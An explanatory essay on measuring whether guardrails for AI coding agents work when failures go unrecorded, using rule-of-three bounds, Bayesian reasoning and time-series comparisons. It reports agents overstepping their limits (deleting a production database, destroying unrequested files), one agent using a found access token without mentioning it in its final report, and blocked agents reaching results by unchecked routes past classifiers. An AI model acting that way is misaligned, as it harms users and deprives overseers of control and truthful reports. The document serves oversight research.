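# Measuring whether a guardrail works when the failures it targets are not recorded

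## How a failure becomes a recorded incident, or fails to

In AI engineering, a guardrail is a rule, filter, hook or permission check meant to stop a particular failure of an AI system. Developers put guardrails around AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call outside services on a user's behalf, because an agent with this access can do damage during an ordinary task. If every failure is recorded, developers can judge a guardrail by installing it and counting the failures that follow. Often nobody has arranged to record every failure, so a low count has several possible causes.

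Suppose a company's coding agent can reach its production database. A guardrail blocks commands that would delete the database, and after some months the incident log contains no deletions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes such a deletion at another company, the car-rental software firm PocketOS. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with one call to a cloud provider. The first company's log could be empty for any of four reasons, and whether the company is safe from a similar deletion depends on which one applies.

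1. No opportunity arose. The agent spent those months on the website's front end and never held a credential that could delete anything.
2. Opportunities arose, and the agent never tried.
3. The agent tried, and the guardrail stopped every attempt.
4. Deletions happened and left no record. A live production database is hard to lose quietly, but a test copy, or a table that nobody opens until the end of the quarter, is easy.

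More than one of these can be true at once, and each calls for a different decision. If nothing ever tests the guardrail, it may not be worth the delay it adds to each command. If it stops an attempt every week, it should stay. If deletions are slipping past unrecorded, the company has to fix both the guardrail and the log.

The ambiguity is common in practice, at least where someone has checked. Gutierrez Public Lab (2026), which publishes experiments on its own AI agents, reviewed 771 sessions (each a continuous run of a system on a task) and listed 150 failure modes, or defined ways of going wrong. For 140 of them, it had no data for judging a guardrail, so it could not tell which failures were "genuinely rare" and which were "not instrumented". The lab's *Guardrail effectiveness audit ships* (2026) reports that one guard, meant to end runaway loops, had never fired in more than 470 sessions,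 and that the lab marked it for possible removal. If that guard logs its own blocks, it stopped no loops in those sessions. The agent may never have entered such a loop, or it may have looped in a form that the guard does not recognise.

A failure mode is *rare* if it happens in few sessions, whether or not anyone notices. It is *uninstrumented* if it leaves no countable record when it happens. A failure mode can be both, and the log would be empty in either case.

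### The chain from opportunity to record

Each of the four histories breaks the same chain at a different link. Let *o* be the chance that a session contains an opportunity, a situation in which the failure could have happened. Let *a* be the chance that the agent then makes an attempt, an action that would have been the failure if nothing had stopped it. The stop rate *b* is the share of attempts that the guardrail blocks. The true base rate *p*, the share of sessions in which the failure happens, is then

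p = o × a × (1 − b)

A failure becomes a recorded incident only if someone or something notices it, writes it down and counts it. Call the chance of all that, once the failure has happened, the recording probability *s*. The rate that appears in the log is

r = p × s

If *o* or *a* is close to zero, or *b* is close to one, there are few failures, so *r* is close to zero. If *s* is close to zero, *r* is too, however many failures there are.

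*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows the links separately in an experiment with a mock service. Dhuri gave three coding agents small tasks, each with a built-in temptation, such as a documented administrator's route that would destroy data, so opportunity was certain (*o* = 1). A gate with a fixed list of forbidden requests stood between the agents and the service. The agents made an attempt in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, so *a* was about 5.6%. The gate denied all 11 forbidden requests, so *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.

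The denied requests never reached the service, so the service's own log contained no trace of them. That log would have looked the same whether the agents had made no such requests or many. Dhuri could tell the difference because the gate also kept a log, though his scoring code skipped the gate's blocks and he had to count them from the run records. In 45 further runs without the gate, requests of the same kind reached the service in 7. The comparison is loose because those runs used a different instruction file and all these counts are small, but it suggests that there were few attempts because of how the agents behaved, and that none reached the service because of the gate.

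OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts behind the gate in its 30 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI made none in 60 runs combined. The pooled rate of 5.6% therefore doesn't match any single agent's rate, which was about 17% for OpenCode and zero for the other two.

The chance of an attempt also depends on the software around the model and the request's wording. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 trials in which a harmless request, such as tidying a folder, left room for the agent to destroy something the user had not mentioned. With permission checks off, agents overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that tends to ask before continuing, and in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. On one matched set of scenarios, Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the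 researchers deleted a passage stating what the user had authorised. These rates apply only to runs that gave the agent an opportunity to overstep. If one ordinary session in a hundred offered such an opportunity, a 17.1% rate would mean one case in about 585 sessions, and a team could easily go a month without one.

The first formula also assumes at most one attempt per session, but agents retry. One of Dhuri's runs included seven forbidden requests. If a guardrail stops 89% of attempts and the seven attempts were independent, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.89 to the seventh power, about 44%. If they were seven copies of one command, a fixed rule would give the same answer each time, so the chance would stay near 89%. Using a per-attempt stop rate in a per-session formula therefore requires knowing how often the agent retries and how much its attempts vary.

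### What goes into the recording probability

The recording probability *s* is the product of three factors. Coverage is the share of sessions that leave a record in which the failure could be found. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures in those records that a detector finds. The third is the chance that someone who sees a finding records it as an incident.

Coverage is often low by design because much of it depends on telemetry, the data a system records automatically about its own operation, and telemetry built for performance work keeps only samples. *What OpenTelemetry can and cannot tell you about your AI agents*, a report by the vendor Kovrr, cites Google's Dapper system, which kept one trace in 1,024. Such a sample will eventually include a recurring slowdown but will almost certainly miss a single deletion. Records can also be complete for one channel and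 missing for another. Qu and colleagues had to add a second audit stream because an agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files bypass the command shell that the first stream monitored.

A detection method can miss many cases even when the records are complete. Dhuri first used a text search of the agents' final messages to find runs in which an agent had asked a person for confirmation. The search found 7, and he brought the count to 28 by reading further candidates himself. He was looking for good behaviour, but a phrase search for bad behaviour has the same weakness. Relying on the agent's own report also misses cases. In nine runs of the same experiment, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project, and in three of those runs its final message didn't mention this.

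Two invented failure modes show how little the recorded rate settles.

| | Rare, well recorded | Common, badly recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an opportunity (o) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of an attempt, given one (a) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Stop rate (b) | 0.90 | 0 |
| True base rate (p) | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chance that someone writes it down | 1.00 | 0.60 |
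| Recording probability (s) | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Recorded rate (r) | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

Over 10,000 sessions, each failure mode yields about nine recorded incidents. Those nine come from 10 failures in the first case and 300 in the second, where the guardrail does nothing. Over 500 sessions, the log has roughly a 64% chance of being empty in both cases, while the expected number of failures is 0.5 in the first and 15 in the second. A zero count puts an upper limit on the recorded rate, as the next section shows, but converting that to a limit on *p* requires a value for *s*.

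Measuring *s* on ordinary sessions and applying it everywhere gives the wrong answer when recording is worst in the places where failures are most likely. Suppose a person watches 9,000 out of 10,000 sessions. The failure happens once per thousand watched sessions and people record 90% of cases, so there are 9 failures and about 8 are logged. The other 1,000 sessions run unattended overnight, with a failure rate of 5% and a recording probability of 10%, so there are 50 failures and 5 are logged. In total there are 59 failures and 13 recorded incidents, so the true *s* is 22%, but the average over sessions is 82%. Dividing the 13 incidents by 82% gives an estimate of 16 failures, which is too low by a factor of nearly four.

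Failures may go unrecorded because the person who approves an agent's actions is often the one who would report a bad one, and that person's attention fades over a long session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid participants stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some failures also destroy their own evidence. *170 Incidents Later*, a self-published account of one agent's harms, describes a cleanup script that deleted 3,011 files recording the agent's earlier sessions. Only 11% of the incidents in that account could be tied to a particular session, so the rest can't be used to determine which protections were in place at the time. Session tags, discussed later, are meant to solve this problem.

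The guardrail also affects which failures remain. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same build command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because its effect depends on a file that the command invokes. A guardrail that checks only the command's text will let the destructive version through, and a search of the logs for suspicious commands will miss it for the same reason. Sensitivity measured on the attempts that a guardrail caught may therefore provide little information about the failures that got past it.

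### Stop rate and effectiveness

People use "effective" of a guardrail in two senses. One is the stop rate *b*: of the attempts made, how many does it block? The other compares the world with the guardrail to the world without it, and from here on "effectiveness" means this second quantity:

effectiveness = 1 − p(with) / p(without)

If the guardrail changes only whether an attempt succeeds, its effectiveness equals *b*. The failure rate is *o* × *a* without the guardrail and *o* × *a* × (1 − *b*) with it, so the guardrail cuts the failure rate by a fraction *b*. But installing a guardrail usually changes other things too.

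Suppose an agent would attempt a deletion in each of 100 sessions, and a guardrail blocks 90% of these attempts. Ten deletions go through. Suppose also that in 40% of the 90 blocked sessions, the agent keeps trying to finish its task and reaches the same result by a route the guardrail does not check. That adds 36 deletions, for a total of 46 compared with 100 without the guardrail, so the guardrail's effectiveness is 54%. Its log still contains 90 successful blocks. Counting the second routes as attempts lowers the stop rate from 90% to 66% (90 of 136), which is still higher than the effectiveness.

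A guardrail can also change the number of attempts. If people trust it enough to let the agent run longer and with wider access, attempts might double from 100 to 200. A 90% stop rate would then let 20 through, for an effectiveness of 80%. Effectiveness can also exceed the stop rate. If the guardrail's presence makes the agent ask first, attempts might halve from 100 to 50. Blocking half of those would leave 25 failures, for a stop rate of 50% and an effectiveness of 75%. Some blocks prevent nothing because the service would have refused the request anyway, as happened in 3 of the 7 runs where a forbidden request reached Dhuri's ungated service.

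The stop rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail in which a second model, a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. Anthropic drew these cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes attempts that nobody noticed, and the 83% catch rate is probably an overestimate. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without reaching the classifier. When Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such edits made up more than a third of the actions that changed anything. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the checks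 altogether. If a quarter of all attempts fell in such sessions, a guardrail that stops 89% of the attempts it checks would stop 67% overall.

Figures in the same announcement allow a rough comparison of the two senses. In the test with paid participants, human reviewers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%, so reviewers let through 86.4% and the classifier let through 11%. If the failure rate depended only on these stop rates, it would be 87% lower under the classifier than under human review. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier, which is 62% lower.

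Blocked agents finding other routes could account for some of the gap, but the data don't show that they do. The participants faced planted commands in a test environment, while the graded sessions were real work. Nobody randomly assigned users to modes, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they exclude whatever the flagging missed. The comparison also had no group without a guardrail, so the 62% is a difference between two guardrails. It doesn't measure p(without), which the definition of effectiveness requires.

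## What a count of zero can show

Suppose a coding agent has run for 500 sessions and the incident log contains no deletions. Assume for now that the log would have caught every deletion (*s* = 1) and that the sessions are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. If the base rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a base rate of 1%, the chance of 500 sessions without a failure would be about 0.7%, so the empty log is strong evidence against a rate that high. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 61%, so an empty log would be unsurprising.

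By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which silence would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If no failures appear in n sessions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. For 500 sessions, the limit is 0.6%. In small samples the rule sets the limit slightly too high. For ten sessions it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues stated it for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

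This rule makes small experiments less reassuring. In Dhuri's test, Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in 60 runs combined. Even assuming both agents make such requests at the same rate, that rate could be as high as 4.9%, or about one run in 20.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the rate *p* were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% chance of lying below 0.6%. The limit also depends on the confidence level chosen. For 500 sessions, it rises to 0.9% at 99% confidence and falls to 0.14% at 50%, a level that car makers sometimes use for components.

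When a team reviews many failure modes that each have a 5% chance of showing no incidents, some will show none. If 150 failure modes each had a true rate of 0.6%, seven or eight of them would show no incidents in 500 sessions by chance. An upper limit that holds for all 150 at once is about 8/n, or 1.6% for 500 sessions.

### When the log misses failures

If only a fraction *s* of failures reach the log, a session produces a recorded incident with probability *p* × *s*. The same derivation then limits the product, and dividing by *s* gives

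p ≈ 3/(n × s)

With *s* = 0.05, the 500 sessions with no recorded failures allow a true rate of up to 12%, or 60 failures. Once *s* drops below 0.6%, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, which rules out nothing, and at *s* = 0 more sessions don't help. The limit can't be computed without a value for *s*. A team that quotes 3/n from its incident log is in effect assuming that the log records every failure. A defensible lower limit on *s* can replace that assumption, and one way to get it is to plant failures, as a later section explains.

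Road statistics show how large the correction can be in a mature reporting system. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016, RAND Corporation) gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in the United States and an estimated true figure of 103. For crashes, it gives 190 reported and an estimated 382. The implied *s* is about 0.75 for injuries and 0.5 for crashes, even though police and insurers both have reasons to record crashes. If a self-driving fleet logged every crash, however minor, comparing its rate with the reported figure would make it look worse than it is.

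The value of *s* depends on the failure mode, so the same log can be useful for one kind of failure and useless for another. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors, so it puts 100 low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months, none has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% for the risk, and *s* is near one because staff would be very unlikely to miss an arrest. For a brief heart rhythm disturbance that ends by itself, *s* might be near zero, because the new policy removed the monitor that would have recorded it.

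### Silence as evidence

An upper limit describes only the worst rate that the log permits. A Bayesian comparison asks how far the silence should move someone between two particular hypotheses. Suppose the failure happens either in 1 session in 10,000 or in 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is the probability of 500 silent sessions under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second:

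LR = [(1 − 0.0001 × s) / (1 − 0.01 × s)]⁵⁰⁰

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The last column below starts from even odds.

| Recording probability (s) | Upper limit on p | Likelihood ratio for "rare" | Probability of "rare" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 145 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.75% | 53 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0 | none | 1 | 50% |

A count of zero is evidence that a failure is absent to the extent that the failure would have been recorded if it were happening. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore right in the bottom row and wrong in the top one. For small rates, the logarithm of the ratio is close to n × s × (0.01 − 0.0001), where n is the number of sessions and *s* is the recording probability, so halving *s* doubles the number of sessions needed for the same evidence. At *s* = 0.05, a team would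 need about 8,000 sessions with no recorded failures to match the evidence from 500 at *s* = 0.8.

The ratio depends mostly on the value *s* would have if the failure were common. Suppose the log catches 80% of failures if they are rare, but they could be common only by happening overnight in unattended sessions, where the log catches 5%. The ratio is then about 1.2. A team that measured 80% during the day and assumed it applied at all times would calculate a ratio of 53.

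Uncertainty about *s* also limits how much a count of zero can show. Suppose the two rates are equally likely at the start, and there is a 90% chance that the log works with *s* = 0.8 and a 10% chance that it is broken and records nothing. After 500 sessions with no entries, the common hypothesis still has a probability of 11%, compared with 2% if the log were known to work. More sessions barely help. The probability reaches a minimum of just under 10% at around 900 sessions, then rises above 12% by 5,000. A working log has a small chance of an entry in every session even if failures are rare, while a broken log has none, so a very long run without entries increasingly suggests that the log is broken. Checking in a single session that the log still records a known failure would be more informative than thousands more sessions without entries.

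None of this shows that the guardrail works, since *p* can be small whatever the stop rate. If attempts occur in 0.2% of sessions, a guardrail that blocks nothing has a 37% chance of showing no failures over 500 sessions. A zero in the guardrail's own log of blocks instead limits how often sessions contain something the guardrail detects. If Gutierrez Public Lab's loop guard logs its blocks, 470 sessions with no logged block put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the share of sessions containing a loop it detects.

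### When the sessions are not what the formula assumes

The *n* in the formula is the number of independent sessions, which is usually smaller than the number of entries in the log. If the 500 sessions are 50 tasks run ten times each, and a given task either always leads to a failure or never does, then the team has only 50 independent observations and the limit is 5.8%. The same applies when *n* counts attempts. Dhuri's gate denied all 11 forbidden requests it received, which would put its miss rate at no more than 24% if the requests were independent. But they came from five runs, including seven from a single run. If the requests within each run were all alike, the gate had only five independent successes, and its miss rate could be as high as 45%.

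Failures can also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons to expect this in software. A first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or the inputs may drift into a region that triggers failures and stay there for a while. They use a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Let λ be the chance that a failure follows a failure. When failures are rare overall, the upper limit becomes roughly

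p ≈ 3/(n × (1 − λ))

If λ is 0.9, failures arrive in streaks of ten on average. A log with no failures then shows only that no streak has begun, and the model's exact solution for 500 sessions gives an upper limit of about 5.5%, nine times the limit under independence. An agent that carries notes or settings between sessions could plausibly fail in streaks like this. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports from related work that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

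If sessions are independent but have different failure rates, 3/n is still a valid upper limit on the average rate across the sessions observed, because the chance of an empty log is never higher than it would be if every session had that average rate. The limit may not hold for other sessions.

Suppose the agent had production credentials in 20 of the 500 sessions and could do no serious damage in the other 480. The upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.6% across all sessions, but it is 14% for the 20 with credentials. If the agent has credentials in half of next month's sessions, the overall rate could reach 7%. If the log also records only 5% of the failures in sessions with credentials, a count of zero in those 20 doesn't rule out any failure rate.

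A new model or a new instruction file creates the same problem over time. Qu and colleagues sharply raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping by deleting one passage from the prompts, so a clean record from before such a change is weak evidence about the sessions after it. If the team switched models after session 450, it has 50 observations of the system it now runs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this point even about repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

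### How far failure-free operation can go

For very low failure rates, the rule of three requires more hours of operation than anyone can supply. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked this out at NASA for software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. That is a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. One copy of the system would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure. These figures assume a constant failure rate. If the rate changes during a flight, testers have to estimate it separately at each stage, which takes even longer.

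Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. Americans suffer 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on those outcomes.

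Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts out regarding every rate as equally plausible. After a failure-free period t₀, this observer's probability of getting through a further period t without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. That record can't justify confidence in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's formula also assumes that every failure is recorded. If only 5% are, 500 sessions with no recorded failures count as 25, and the chance that the next 500 are truly free of failures is about 5%. Littlewood and Strigini concede that treating every failure rate as equally plausible is unrealistic. They therefore also asked what prior belief would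 let someone conclude, from 1,000 clean hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. In their example, the observer must start with a 46% probability that it will last that long, which the test raises to 50%.

Testers can run many copies of a computer system more quickly and cheaply than they can test cars. A team running 1,000 agent sessions a day would need about eight years to collect the three million silent sessions that limit a rate to one in a million, and a large provider could do it much faster. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster machines had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said that other doubts then take over, such as whether the harness and the procedure that judges each result deserve complete trust. The doubt about the judging procedure concerns *s*, and at *s* = 0.05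 the team would need 60 million sessions instead of three million. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because they think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

Multiplying the miss rates of several stacked guardrails is valid only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli explain why confirming independence takes the same impossible amount of testing. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment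 they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Two filters that both read only the text of a command would be prone to joint failures, since a harmless-looking command with a destructive effect would get past both.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Zhao and colleagues reply that assessors need not ignore what they knew before the test. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few people can justify one, and when the test records no failures, the prior's shape largely determines the result. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this engineering goal". It then uses whichever distribution consistent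 with that statement gives the least support to the claim.

When the test produces no failures, that worst distribution has a simple form. Call the goal ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the rate to rule out *p*. The worst case puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, as bad as a system can be while still meeting the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to expose. To reach confidence *c* that the rate is no higher than *p*, the number of failure-free trials is then approximately

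n ≈ ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

In this example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, but the test only has to show with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, well above the RAND figure. As the claim gets closer to the goal, the denominator shrinks and the required mileage rises, soon exceeding RAND's for any assessor who still needs the test.

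The prior reduces the number of miles needed. Going from 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1) takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, which 69 million miles provide. The sceptic needs a ratio of 171, and therefore 476 million miles. For agent sessions, the number needed is also divided by *s*, the share of failures the log catches. Suppose a team has 90% prior confidence that its failure rate meets a goal 100 times lower than 0.6%. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.6%, it needs about 126 sessions with no recorded failures if the log catches everything, and about 2,500 if it catches 5%.

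*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against this kind of caution, holding that it is better to be candid than conservative and to state a full prior. One reason is that cautious figures can mislead when used in later calculations. With no failures seen, a failure mode monitored for 50 sessions has an upper limit of 6%, and one monitored for 5,000 has a limit of 0.06%. A team that divided its effort according to those limits would spend most of it on whatever it had monitored least, which may not be where the danger is. The objection seems right for deciding where to spend effort, but the worst case is closer to what an assessor needs when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. Salako and Muhammad add that the worst prior for one claim is generally not the worst for another, so the calculation must be redone whenever the claim changes.

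Either way, the prior needs evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. Salako and Muhammad mention long successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent would be a credential that cannot delete anything, or a rule short enough for someone to check every case. A good record with earlier products is weaker support than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts from ignorance and sees a development method succeed *n* times out of *n* should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier systems, each shown to meet the goal.

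A long test can be pointless if the assessor starts with too little confidence. Salako and Zhao, who allow for doubt about whether runs are independent, find that such an assessor will eventually become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. A broken log creates the same problem. It would stay empty however long the test ran, so only evidence from outside the test can make that explanation improbable. That evidence must also be separate from the empty log. If a team is 90% confident in its guardrail because it has never seen an incident, entering the empty log into the formula counts the same evidence twice.

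## Before-and-after comparisons when the guardrail does the recording

An empty log means more if the same log contained failures before the guardrail was installed. Suppose a log shows that a coding agent deleted files without permission eight times in 400 sessions before a team installed a guardrail, and twice in the next 400. The team can conclude that the guardrail prevented three-quarters of the failures only if the failure rate would otherwise have stayed the same and the log included the same share of failures in both periods. If the guardrail keeps its own log, switching it on changes what gets recorded.

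An interrupted time series allows for a failure rate that was already changing. It compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a change, usually by fitting one straight line to each period. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives the regression equation as

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the outcome at time *t*, and *T* is time measured from the moment of the change. Xₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and εₜ is random error. β₀ is the level the earlier trend reaches at the moment of the change, and β₁ is the slope of that trend. β₂ is the immediate change in level, and β₃ is the change in slope. If failures were already falling by one a month, β₁ accounts for that decline, and only a departure from it counts as an effect. The periods before and after the change each need at least two measurements, because one point can't determine a slope.

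Incident counts suit a version that models the logarithm of the expected count. *Assessment of effectiveness of DAMaN*, a plan for evaluating a malaria programme in Odisha, India, uses this version for monthly cases and adjusts for population. With sessions in place of population, it becomes

log(expected incidents) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + log(sessions)

The last term accounts for months with more sessions having more incidents. The exponential of β₂ is the rate just after the change divided by the rate that the earlier trend predicted, so a value of 0.25 would mean the rate was 75% lower than predicted.

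*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) shows how much a longer series can change the interpretation of a before-and-after comparison. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and its governor ordered a crackdown on speeding. The next year there were 284 deaths, and he credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell plotted the deaths for each year from 1951 to 1959. The drop in 1956 was the largest in the series, but three others were nearly as large, and two of the rises were larger. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had some effect, because deaths kept falling for three more years, and faster than in four comparable states.

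Those states shared Connecticut's weather and its improvements in car safety, so they gave Campbell a rough idea of what would have happened anyway. A failure mode that the guardrail doesn't target can serve the same purpose. If it becomes rarer in the same week as the targeted one, the likely cause is something else, such as a new model. Campbell also warned that the method can detect only abrupt changes. A team that adjusts its guardrail a little every week will find it hard to distinguish any effect from the background trend.

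### Two ways for a recorded rate to change

The recorded rate is r = p × s, the true base rate times the recording probability. Taking logarithms gives

log r = log p + log s

The step β₂ in a regression on recorded incidents therefore estimates the step in log *p* plus the step in log *s*. More months of data make this estimate more precise but can't separate the two steps.

The two terms moved in opposite directions for burglary in Portland, Oregon. Schneider (1975), in *Crime and Victimization in Portland*, compared two surveys that asked households about every burglary they had suffered, including those not reported to the police. The last row and last column below follow from her figures.

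| | 1971–72 | 1973–74 | Change in natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries per 1,000 households (p) | 151 | 127 | −0.17 |
| Share reported to the police (s) | 50% | 71% | +0.35 |
| Reported burglaries per 1,000 households (r) | 75.5 | 90 | +0.18 |

Burglaries fell by 16% while reported burglaries rose by 19%. Anyone judging the city's efforts by police statistics would have concluded that they had failed.

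One of those efforts probably contributed to the rise in reporting. Schneider's *Evaluation of the Portland Neighborhood-Based Anti-Burglary Program* (1975) covers a scheme in which residents engraved their valuables, put warning stickers on their doors and met to discuss prevention. Burglars hit 6.9% of homes with stickers in a year and 10.1% of homes without them, a relative difference of 32%. But victims who took part in the scheme reported burglaries to the police about 80% of the time or more, compared with 65% for people who had never heard of it. If those shares apply to the homes with and without stickers, the reported rates would be 5.5% and 6.6%, and the relative difference in police records would be only half as large. Residents also chose whether to take part, so the scheme may not have caused all of the 32% difference.

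The reporting bias made the Portland scheme look worse than it was. With an AI agent, the bias can make a guardrail look either worse or better than it is. If the guardrail starts logging attempts nobody used to notice, *s* rises and the failure appears to become more common. Closing a well-logged route while leaving a badly logged one open lowers *s*, so the failure appears to go away.

Comparing an outcome that is easy to miss with one that is hard to miss can expose a change in *s*. Campbell shows that when Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police and reformed their record-keeping, recorded thefts of less than $50 jumped, while recorded homicides hardly changed. Police had presumably been recording nearly all homicides already, so the reform could add few to the count. A team could make the same check by comparing recorded overwrites of test files with recorded losses of production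 databases.

### The bloomnet audit

Gutierrez Public Lab's May 2026 audit covers "bloomnet", one developer's set of guardrails for a coding agent. It had no data for 140 of its 150 failure modes and used a before-and-after design for the other 10. The audit is small and self-published, but its five stages cover every step from raw files to a claimed reduction.

1. A script counted sessions in the agent's history file and found 771 over 100 days.
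2. Another script collected failure modes from 75 memory files, which hold standing instructions for the agent, and 81 notes on past mistakes. After merging entries with similar wording, it had 150 failure modes.
3. The lab dated 123 interventions from version histories and file creation dates. Of these, 75 were memory rules, which the agent can ignore. Others were hooks, scripts that run automatically at fixed points and can block an action.
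4. It reconstructed 131 incidents, made up of 59 blocked attempts from the guardrails' own logs and 72 completed failures from written notes.
5. It computed incidents per session before and after each intervention. Of the ten failure modes with data, it classed three as resolved and seven as open.

The lab's write-up calls the 771 both "sessions" and "session-days". A session that runs past midnight could count as one session but two session-days, so every rate in the audit is somewhat uncertain. The lab describes the design as an interrupted time series, but the last stage computes a single rate for each period and fits no trend. The design is therefore closer to the two-year comparison that Governor Ribicoff relied on, which Campbell classed as very weak.

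The audit's strongest case is a guardrail on the agent's connection to Gmail. The failure happened five times in 690 sessions before the guardrail and not at all in the 81 sessions after it, which the lab reports as a 100% reduction. The earlier rate was 5/690, or about 0.72%. If nothing had changed, the chance of no failures in 81 sessions would have been

(1 − 0.0072)⁸¹ ≈ 0.55

Even if the guardrail did nothing, there would therefore be a more than 50% chance of seeing no failures in 81 sessions. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 412 sessions without a failure. By the rule of three, the 81 sessions are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3.7%, five times the earlier rate.

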